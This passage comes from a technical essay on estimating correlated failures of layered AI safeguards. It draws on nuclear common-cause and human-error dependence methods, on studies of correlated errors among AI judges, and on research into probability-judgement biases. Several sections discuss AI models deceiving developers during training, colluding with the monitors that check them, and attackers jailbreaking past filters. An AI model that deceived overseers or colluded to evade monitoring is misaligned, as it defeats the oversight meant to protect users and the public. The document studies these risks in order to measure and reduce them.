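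After a breakdown, a plant owner will often test the other two generators and report that they work. The NRC does not allow analysts to lower the probability again because of such a test. Even the raised probability is only about 0.4%, so the other generators would be expected to pass, and lowering it whenever they did would remove a small but possibly important risk from nearly every assessment. The rule makes sense for judging how dangerous a lapse in maintenance was, but it would make less sense for forecasting whether those two generators will start tomorrow, since a successful test is some evidence that they will.

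The industry has objected to a different part of the procedure, the pooling of all causes in ordinary alpha factors. If damp ruins a generator, the revised probability still reflects design errors and careless maintenance elsewhere. INL responded by calculating separate alpha factors for five groups of causes. The NRC handbook advises against using these separate factors as best estimates, partly because they depend on how often plants have recorded each cause. A design flaw that would certainly disable every generator might look harmless if it had rarely occurred.

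Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, find further problems from the industry's side. The database permits only one cause per event, though most failures have several, and the coding is inconsistent. One shared event is attributed to a manufacturing error, for example, while the failure of one of its three components is attributed to wear. About a quarter of the cause-specific estimates have an error factor above 20, which roughly means the upper bound is more than 20 times the median. Wishart and colleagues would discard these estimates and, where analysts still need a number, obtain it another way, such as by expert elicitation. So even with decades of records, engineers may have to rely on experts for the most specific conditional probabilities.

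### Dependence between human errors

In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the NRC on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Analysts still use its formulas for dependence. They first estimate N, the probability that an operator gets a task wrong if no earlier error influences it. They then choose one of five levels of dependence on the preceding error.

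| Level of dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | If N = 0.01 | If N = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.144 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The five formulas are really one. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write it as an average of 1 and N. With their percentage as a fraction, a, it is

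P(second error | first error) = a + (1 − a) × N

The weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1, and it plays much the same role as β. When N is small, the conditional probability depends almost entirely on the weight. The label "low dependence" is misleading, because this level multiplies an error probability of 0.01 by six, to 0.06. Making the second task ten times more reliable only reduces that conditional probability to 0.051.

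Analysts usually choose the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew does both tasks, close together in time, in the same place and without new cues such as an alarm. Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, warn that many analysts apply these criteria automatically, without first asking why one error would lead to the other. The same crew can do two unrelated tasks in the same room within an hour. Crews working years apart can also make the same mistake, because everybody at the plant has come to regard a fault as normal.

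Whaley and colleagues also distinguish dependence from a shared influence. If poor working practices contribute to two otherwise unrelated errors, they record the practices as a factor in each error and do not call the errors dependent. This works if the analyst knows about the practices and has raised the probability of both errors to account for them. If the analyst doesn't know, the practices are a hidden condition, like the rare language, and the errors are not independent.

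### Testing the THERP weights

The weights 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from an experiment in which students operated a simplified reactor simulator, raising its power from 2% to 50%. For each pair of tasks, they counted the students who failed the first task, w, and those who failed both, m. Rearranging the formula gives

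a = (m − w × N) / (w × (1 − N))

In one pair of tasks, five of 15 students failed the first and one of those five also failed the second, so the observed conditional probability of failing the second is 0.2. The estimated weight is just under 20%, the lowest of the eight estimates listed, and two of the others are 100%. Taken at face value, the results suggest that THERP's low and moderate levels are too low for tasks like these.

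The evidence is weak, however. Each of the eight estimates depends on one or two students who failed both tasks, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student. The value of N is a bigger problem. Yang and Park assumed it was 0.001, a standard figure from another method, because they thought earlier errors had already affected every task in the experiment. But students failed several of the tasks about 13% of the time. If N were 0.13 for the second task in the pair above, the same data would give a weight of 8% instead of 20%, so some of the apparent dependence may just be inexperience.

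Yang and Park also tested what predicts the weight. Dependence was weaker when the two tasks used different areas of the screen, as one would expect. It was stronger when the tasks involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it are parts of one continuous job. They call the analysis preliminary and are adding data.

### Modelling what the first error changes

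Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) describe an alternative developed by the NRC in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*. It starts with how the first error changes the situation in which people attempt the second task, rather than with a general level of dependence. The first error might leave them less time, or use up water or staff they will need. They might also carry over the mistaken understanding of the plant that caused the first error.

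The analyst first checks whether the two tasks share any of five things: equipment or function, timing, personnel, location, and procedures. If they share none, the errors are independent. If the first error makes the second inevitable, the second has a probability of 1. Otherwise the analyst goes through a list of specific ways in which the first error could make the second task harder and strikes out those that don't apply. Each remaining item has a low, medium or high value, d, and the values combine with N as follows:

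P(second error | first error) = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − d1) × (1 − d2) × …

Suppose N is 0.01 and two items remain, with invented values of 0.05 for lost time and 0.10 for a persistent misunderstanding. The result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.15, the same as moderate dependence in THERP. With only one item, the formula is identical to THERP's, with d as the weight. The new method's advantage is that the analyst can see what produced the 0.15 and what might reduce it. A more detailed version drops the weights and recalculates the second error's probability for the changed situation.

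The method works on pairs of errors, so an analyst has to split a longer chain, such as three errors in a row, into pairs. Judging each pair separately can miss what two earlier failures show in combination, as with the third diesel generator.

### Minimum values for joint errors

If an analyst treats three errors as independent and gives each a probability of one in 1,000, the calculated chance of all three is one in a billion. Few people believe any crew is that reliable. In 2005, the NRC's guidance on good practice suggested that the joint probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence should not be below one in 100,000 without a specific justification. The reason was that something outside the model, even a heart attack in the control room, could always defeat several actions at once.

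*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) sets out the arguments for and against minimum bounds. Software for these assessments discards sequences with very low probabilities, so if analysts wrongly assume that errors are independent, an important sequence can be dropped before any reviewer sees it. Analysts also vary widely in how well they handle dependence, and no current method fully covers influences such as a poor safety culture or a crew overwhelmed by distractions.

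A minimum probability, or floor, can distort the results. Suppose two accident sequences start from the same event and each receives the minimum of 0.00001. The model adds them to get 0.00002, but if the floor represents the chance of a heart attack that would defeat the crew in both sequences, the correct total is 0.00001. A floor also gives the same probability to a sequence with two or three chances to recover and one with four or five, which could lead a plant to train its operators for the wrong emergencies. It also doesn't show how to make the crew more reliable.

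The case for some minimum is strong, since it represents a cause that makes every action fail at once, like γ in Eslamimehr's bound on AI safeguards. Analysts double count that cause because they apply the minimum separately to each sequence. Modelling the heart attack as a single event shared by both sequences would avoid this, but analysts can do so only for causes that someone has identified.

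The NRC's 2025 handbook treats the floor as a default. An analyst can go below 0.00001 with good reason to think there is little or no dependence, but should consult a specialist first when the assessment will determine how seriously the regulator treats a plant's lapse. The handbook sets the same minimum for a single error and mentions Three Mile Island, where operators failed to correct their mistakes over many hours.

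### What carries over to AI

AI developers could keep almost the same records as nuclear engineers. For each dangerous request that got past at least one safeguard, they could note how many others failed or would have failed, and why. They could also adopt the rule that when one safeguard fails, they raise their estimate of how likely the others are to fail.

The equipment formulas fit AI safeguards poorly because they assume near-identical components. In an alpha-factor group, every component has the same failure probability, Q, and every pair is equally likely to fail together. Refusal training, an output filter and human reviewers have different failure rates and different weaknesses. The THERP formula suits them better because it needs only the next safeguard's ordinary failure probability and a weight for its dependence on the earlier ones. Experts could also use THERP's dependence levels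 to give their answers.

Nuclear values for the weight would be badly wrong for at least some AI safeguards. When one of the two AI judges described earlier missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. This corresponds to a weight of about 0.44, close to THERP's "high" level. With the generic nuclear α2 of 0.02 as the weight, the predicted miss rate for the other judge would have been about 12%.

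AI developers also lack comparable data to replace those values. The US nuclear industry recorded some 400 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020, on equipment whose design changes slowly, and its analysts still struggle to estimate parameters for particular components and causes. AI safeguards rarely stay the same long enough to build up such a record.

The greatest difference is that pumps and generators have no adversary. The failures in the database come from wear, weather, bad designs and human mistakes, and nobody was searching for a weakness that several components shared. The nearest equivalent is extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intakes. Wishart and colleagues report an α2 of 0.219 for failures of this kind, more than ten times the generic value. They argue that analysts should model the storm or debris as the start of the accident and estimate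 how each component performs under it, rather than average such events into the parameters for random failures. An analyst of AI safeguards could treat a skilled attacker the same way, using a separate event tree that starts from the attack and has its own failure probability at every branch.

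## How much do the failures of AI safeguards overlap?

AI developers have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's database of joint failures, so an expert has to estimate the overlap from indirect evidence. Some of that evidence is Dung and Mai's theoretical analysis of which methods of making a model safe would fail under the same conditions. The rest comes from experiments that measure how often AI models make the same mistakes on ordinary tasks. Those experiments are relevant because many safeguards consist of one AI model checking another.

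### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai analyse seven techniques, three of which use feedback to adjust a model already trained on a large body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI rates the answers using written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

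The other four work differently. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains those AIs to match the combined result, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

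A failure mode, as Dung and Mai use the term, is a condition under which a technique has a "non-negligible chance" of failing to provide safety. They consider seven:

- Safety tax: the technique costs so much money or performance that developers don't use it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin pretending to share their developers' aims early in training.
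- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine a technique that uses one of them to watch another.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
- Checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Generalisation: the lessons of safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

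In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
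| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven failure modes. All three start from the same kind of model and depend on feedback, so none of them helps much if the model is faking good behaviour or the supervisor can't tell a good answer from a bad one. They are also cheap and easy to combine, so the techniques a company is most likely to use together are the ones whose failures overlap most.

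Generalisation is the only failure mode that debate and representation engineering share, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two. But they know of no highly capable general system trained with debate, so it is unclear whether the combination would work.

### What the table leaves open

The table records the theoretical judgements of two people, who call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of the seven conditions holds, and that each of two techniques fails 5% of the time when it doesn't. If each fails 10% of the time when the condition holds, the ordinary failure probability is 6% and the conditional failure probability is about 7%. If each fails 90% of the time when the condition holds, the figures are 22% and 75%. The table could show "yes" for both techniques in either case.

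Counting the failure modes that safeguards share isn't enough to tell how likely the safeguards are to fail together, because some modes are more likely than others and the modes overlap. For example, if a model behaves well in training but differently after release, the cause could be deception, bad generalisation or both.

Dung and Mai's text is also inconsistent with their table in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. They call capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. In their discussion, they also treat representation engineering as free of the generalisation problem, which contradicts both the table and their earlier analysis. The version they published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI still contains these discrepancies.

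The discrepancy over iterated amplification affects one of their conclusions, that iterated amplification and Scientist AI are promising because they have the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes, more than representation engineering, which has two.

Another limit is that all seven are ways of building or training a model. In the chatbot example, they would concern the first safeguard, refusal training, and Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring after release. Some of the failure modes could still affect later safeguards. For example, a model might collude with the AI that filters its output or deceive the people who review its conversations. An expert could therefore use the list to find hidden conditions to consider, though it doesn't show how much difference each would make.

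### The problem of an intelligent adversary

A list of failure modes can also miss correlations that an adversary creates. Someone who keeps trying can get past several safeguards even if the safeguards have nothing in common, and comparing them beforehand would not reveal this risk.

Two of the seven conditions, deception and collusion, already describe an adversary, the AI itself, which partly answers the objection. What the safeguards have in common still affects how hard it is for human attackers to find a request that gets past them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists six things to compare: training data, the model's ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding software, method of checking, and the standard the check applies. If two safeguards differ on most of the six, an attacker will usually need to exploit two separate weaknesses with one request, which should take more work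 than exploiting a single shared one.

This reply supports raising the conditional failure probability when safeguards share a failure mode on the list, but finding no shared failure mode is a poor reason to lower it if attackers can make many attempts.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Measuring overlap requires a correction for accuracy, because two models that are nearly always right will agree most of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard correction:

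κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they are instead both wrong on 5%, they are both right on 85% and agree on 90%. Then κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

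Here the models are equally accurate and each answer is either right or wrong, so κ equals the correlation between their errors. It is also the weight in the THERP formula from nuclear engineering, which gives the probability that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong as 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.10, or about 50%.

Goel and colleagues refined the measure for multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike.

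*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a harder set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after adjusting for developer and architecture.

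These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not conditional failure probabilities. If the second model checks the first by comparing answers, an analyst also needs the probability that the second model is wrong when the first is. For example, if the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it will miss 30% of the first model's mistakes.

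The agreement is even stronger on some subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two answers. A judge makes an error when its choice differs from the reference label. The last column below applies the THERP formula to their results, treating the judges in each group as equally accurate.

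| Judges | Type of answers | Ordinary error rate | Error correlation | Error rate when another judge in the group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | General | 34% | 0.20 | 47% |
| Three Gemini models | General | 13% | 0.42 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | General | 8% | 0.56 | 60% |
| Five small open-weight models | Safety | 35% | 0.29 | 54% |
| Three Gemini models | Safety | 35% | 0.32 | 56% |
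| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Safety | 29% | 0.60 | 72% |

On the general answers, the best judges erred about a quarter as often as the small ones. But when one of the best judges erred, another was at least as likely to err too as in the weaker groups. Replacing two weak checkers with two strong ones would still reduce joint failures from about 16% of cases to 5%, because the first check would fail less often. The second check would add less than its own test score suggests.

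The highest correlations come from a small sample. Each of the three best judges made only about 32 errors on the 400 general pairs, an error rate of 8%, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

Goel, Kim and Hossain and their colleagues all found that the failures of more accurate models overlap more. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programs written by twelve models. The strongest models' failures were the least similar to other models' failures, apparently because the strongest models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared.

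Overlap was still large in that study. On average, about 66% of pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure was 72% for tests of extreme or unusual inputs, but there were about twice as many of those tests, which makes a correlation easier to detect. Majority voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. Groups of three and five programs both achieved about 44% of the gain that would be possible if their failures were independent, but programs that all came from the same model achieved only about a quarter of it.

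Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs that failed in different ways often did so for the same reason. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. Someone who looked only at which tests each program failed would think the faults were more varied than they were.

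Mistakes in the labels used to score judges may be one reason for the conflict over capability. Suppose 4% of the labels in a set of two-way choices are wrong, and two judges each make a real mistake on 4% of the choices, independently of each other. Each will appear to be wrong about 7.7% of the time, and when one appears wrong, the other will too half the time. The apparent correlation is 0.46, even though their real mistakes are unrelated. As judges improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors, so measured overlap can rise even if real overlap doesn't.

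Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation in their main group of weaker judges. But those judges make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels hardly matter, so the result is little reassurance about the best judges. Nogueira and colleagues' test results are probably less affected by bad labels, since they come from running human-written solutions, but their study left out the largest models. It is still unclear whether overlap grows with capability, but the evidence is against assuming that overlap disappears.

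Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a different objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the same two collections of multiple-choice answers that Garg had earlier studied with Kim, using a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on the question's difficulty as well as the model's ability. In the smaller collection, most of the excess agreement disappeared and some of it became slightly negative. In the larger and more varied collection, some excess agreement remained, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models.

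The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so if similar models get questions wrong because of a shared blind spot, those questions look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this weakness themselves. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models disappeared, and it reappeared as they added models from other companies.

This dispute about the cause matters mainly when an expert is choosing a remedy, and less when estimating a conditional failure probability. A question that is hard for every model makes a second check more likely to fail, as with Eckhardt and Lee's programs, and so does a shared flaw.

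### When one model checks another

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, and the effect remained after adjusting for those models' actual accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions. A filter with the same bias would be most lenient towards the mistakes it was least able to detect.

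Companies often try to avoid this by using a checker from another developer, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models improved voting more than changing the programming language or the instructions did. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of models from one company (0.40). Ron and colleagues compared programs written by different AI coding agents and found 158 pairs in which both programs failed on some inputs. In 87 of these pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

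*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system in which some models propose a verdict on a claim and another, the auditor, helps decide whether to certify it. The paper tested the system on claims that the proposers' model got wrong when it judged them alone. When the auditor was that same model, 24 of the 52 verdicts the system certified on these claims were wrong, compared with 32 of 59 when the auditor came from a different model family. The samples are too small to show that changing the auditor did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

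A weaker checker can sometimes catch more of a strong model's mistakes than a second strong model would. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and the small open-weight ones. This implies that a small model, which is wrong on about a third of all pairs, would be wrong on about 43% of a leading model's mistakes, compared with about 50% for a second leading model. The small model would also flag about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, so a company that acted on every flag would block a great deal of harmless material.

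Checks that don't rely on a language model may do better. For example, the failures of the text-matching rules described earlier were almost independent of an AI judge's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also expects fixed rules and mathematical proofs to avoid the blind spots of AI models, though only for the kinds of fault that those rules and proofs cover.

All of these measurements come from ordinary tasks, and a safeguard can fail in ways that don't resemble errors on those tasks. When refusal training fails, for instance, the model may recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. A filter that recognises the same harm would still block the answer. A THERP weight of around 0.5 is a more reasonable starting point than zero for two leading AI models that judge the same material, but the evidence is much less direct for refusal training followed by a filter. Goel and colleagues mention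 one discouraging precedent. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but a later study found that the two work in similar ways.

### Safeguards that are missing together

Error correlations also don't measure mistakes in how a company deploys its safeguards. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were all missing from its human-feedback platforms because of the same gap in coverage, which is unrelated to how similar the classifiers' errors are.

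Even a small gap of this kind can let through more dangerous exchanges than all other failures combined. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of dangerous exchanges and their failures are independent, so 0.25% get past both. If 1% of dangerous exchanges go through a channel that neither classifier covers, the share that gets past both rises to about 1.25%, five times as much. Making the classifiers more accurate or less alike would leave most of that risk in place.

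## How well do people judge conditional probabilities?

An expert with good evidence about how safeguards overlap still has to turn that evidence into a probability. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked people how likely one event is given another and compared their answers with known frequencies or the rules of probability. They have found several consistent errors, some of which would make a chain of safeguards look safer than it is and others more dangerous, so no single correction would fix them all.

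### Confusing a probability with its inverse

In a problem that psychologists have used for decades, 1% of the women screened for breast cancer have it, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of having cancer (8 in 103). The most common answer is around 80%, which is the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive.

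Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, examined this substitution of P(B | A) for P(A | B). They gave 45 people problems that asked how likely a hypothesis was given some evidence, and how likely it was to be false given the same evidence. The two answers should add up to 1, but the inverse probabilities need not. In the mammogram problem they are 0.80 and 0.096, which add up to 0.896. The sums of participants' answers differed from 1 in the way the inverse probabilities predicted. Ignoring how common the disease is would not produce this pattern, because it would lead to answers of 0.89 and 0.11, which add up to 1.

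In a chain of safeguards, P(F2 | F1) and P(F1 | F2) can differ greatly. Among Knight and Leveson's programs, one program (A) failed in all 323 cases where another (B) failed, but B failed in only 35% of the cases where A did. Confusing the two probabilities raises the estimate of P(F2 | F1) if the later safeguard is more reliable than the earlier one and lowers it if it is less reliable. Suppose refusal training fails on 20% of harmful requests, the filter on 2%, and both on 1%. P(F2 | F1) is then 5% and P(F1 | F2) is 50%. An expert who gave 50% for P(F2 | F1) would imply that both safeguards fail on 10% of requests, which is impossible because the filter fails on only 2%.

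Experts can make the same mistake about a hidden condition. In the rare-language example, refusal training fails on 90% of requests in that language, but only 69% of its failures are on such requests. The gap widens when the condition is rarer. If one request in 100 were in the language, instead of one in five, only 8% of refusal failures would involve it. An expert who used 90% instead of 8% would estimate that the filter has an 82% chance of failing once refusal training has failed, when the correct figure is 17%.

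### Looking for a cause

*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) describes earlier experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People gave more weight to evidence about a possible cause of an event than to equally informative evidence about a possible effect. For example, if blue eyes are equally common in both generations, a mother's blue eyes and her daughter's are equally good evidence about each other. Most people who thought there was a difference said that a daughter was more likely to have blue eyes if her mother did than a mother was if her daughter did.

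This preference matters because an earlier failure is often a symptom of a hidden condition, such as a request in a rare language, rather than a cause of the next failure. An expert has to infer from the first failure that the request may be in a rare language, then judge how likely the filter is to fail on such a request. An expert who looks only for a way the first failure could cause the second will find none, since the filter is a separate program, and may answer 0.26 when the correct probability is 0.65.

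People can also err when reasoning forward. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports experiments with undergraduates and with medical professionals, who answered questions about mental illness. Both groups neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect to its cause. An expert who imagines a request in the rare language could similarly forget that the filter sometimes fails for unrelated reasons, and so underestimate its probability of failure.

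Burns and Pearl tested whether people are less accurate when they reason from effects to causes. They had 107 engineering undergraduates answer 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. Then 58 graduate students, whose pay depended on their accuracy, estimated proportions among those undergraduates for 12 pairs of questions. For example, some estimated what proportion of students with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes, and others estimated what proportion of blue-eyed students had blue-eyed mothers. Burns and Pearl used Bayes' theorem to convert each set of estimates into the other direction, so they could compare the two on the same quantity. Only nine of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference, and reasoning from cause to effect was more accurate in six of those.

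People can apparently reason from effects to causes about as well as from causes to effects, at least on familiar subjects and when they are asked to. Asking an expert for P(F2 | F1) doesn't prompt them to reason about causes, because the question mentions only two effects and the expert has to think of the cause.

### Revising too little

Navarrete and Mandel's collection *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016) credits the psychologist Ward Edwards with pioneering the first wave of research on how people revise probabilities. That research found that people revise them too little, an error known as conservatism.

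In the best-known demonstration, one bag contains 70% red poker chips and 30% blue ones, and a second bag has the proportions reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so only the surplus of four red chips matters. The odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically estimated this probability at between 70% and 80%, which would be right for a surplus of between one and two chips.

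In a chain of safeguards, the same error would be under-updating, which means moving too little from the ordinary failure probability to the conditional one. In the rare-language example, each failure is nine times as likely if the request is in that language, so each failure should multiply the odds that the request is in that language by nine. Suppose an expert gives each failure a third of its proper weight, roughly as people did with the chips. The expert would then multiply the odds by only the cube root of nine, or about 2.1.

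| Safeguards that have failed | Correct probability of the rare language | Expert's probability | Correct probability that the next safeguard fails | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Refusal training | 69% | 34% | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Refusal training and filter | 95% | 52% | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The expert's joint failure probability is 0.05, about a third of the correct 0.147. It is still nearly three times the 0.018 that comes from assuming independence, so revising too little is much better than not revising at all.

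The second wave of research, led by Kahneman and Tversky, found that people often ignore base rates (how common something was before the new evidence). That can make them revise too much. In the mammogram problem, the probability of cancer should rise from 1% to 8%, but people raise it to 80%. The two findings are compatible because the problems differ. The bags start out equally likely, so ignoring the base rate does no harm, but people have to combine 12 weak pieces of evidence. The mammogram problem has a very low base rate and one striking piece of evidence.

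When judging safeguards, experts seem more likely to update too little if they think the hidden condition is fairly common, and to overreact if it is very rare and the first failure is dramatic. For example, an expert who hears that a model hid its behaviour in one test might overreact by giving too little thought to how few models do so.

### Overestimating conjunctions

Experts could skip the conditional probabilities and directly estimate the probability of a conjunction, an event that happens only if several others all happen. Here, the conjunction is that all the safeguards fail. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between gambles. They preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) to betting on drawing one once from a bag that was half red (50%). They also preferred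 the half-red bag to betting on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (52%). Both times, they chose the bet that was slightly less likely to win. Their estimates for the whole series seem to have stayed too close to the 90% or 10% chance on each draw.

An expert with the same bias would estimate a joint failure probability too close to that of a single safeguard, and so too high. With repeated attacks, people with this bias would tend to underestimate the chance that at least one attack succeeds, because they would be influenced by the tiny chance of success on each attempt.

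In *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people sometimes think a conjunction is more probable than one of its parts, which it can never be. They called this the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

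Doctors made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to judge which symptoms patients were likely to have. In one problem, the patient was a woman with a blood clot in the lung. The internists typically ranked partial paralysis, which is unusual with this condition, as less likely than partial paralysis and shortness of breath together. Across five such problems, they made this mistake 91% of the time.

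Professional forecasters also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress estimated the probability of political and economic events in the following year. One group gave an average of 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group gave an average of 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. Adding the invasion, a plausible cause of a suspension, more than tripled the average estimate, although both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

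A causal connection also mattered in other problems. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% of students chose the second. Only 29% chose the combination when one man had the heart attack and another, unrelated man was over 55. A story about safeguards could mislead experts in the same way. "A criminal group finds a new jailbreak and gets a harmful answer past the filter" might seem more probable than "a harmful answer gets past the filter", because it explains how the failure happens.

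Stories can also make a chain of safeguards look too safe. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios makes an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A developer's account of how its safeguards will stop an attack describes a plan of this kind.

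The conjunction fallacy became much less common when the question asked for counts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. Sixty-five percent of students gave a higher answer to the second question than to the first. That share fell to 25% when the questions asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

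### Rival explanations

Many later experiments have reproduced the conjunction fallacy, so psychologists mainly disagree about its cause. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people replace the question about probability with an easier one about resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller, and people's average rankings by probability matched their rankings by resemblance almost perfectly.

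People may also misread "bank teller" as a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share of students who rated the conjunction higher fell from 82% to 57%, so misunderstanding may explain some of the effect but probably not most of it. It explains even less of the doctors' answers. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of them how they had read the question, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be among the patient's symptoms, not the only one.

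A more recent theory is that people reason soundly from noisy memories. To judge how often something happens, a person recalls cases and counts them, but misreads each case with probability d. If the true proportion is p, the average estimate is

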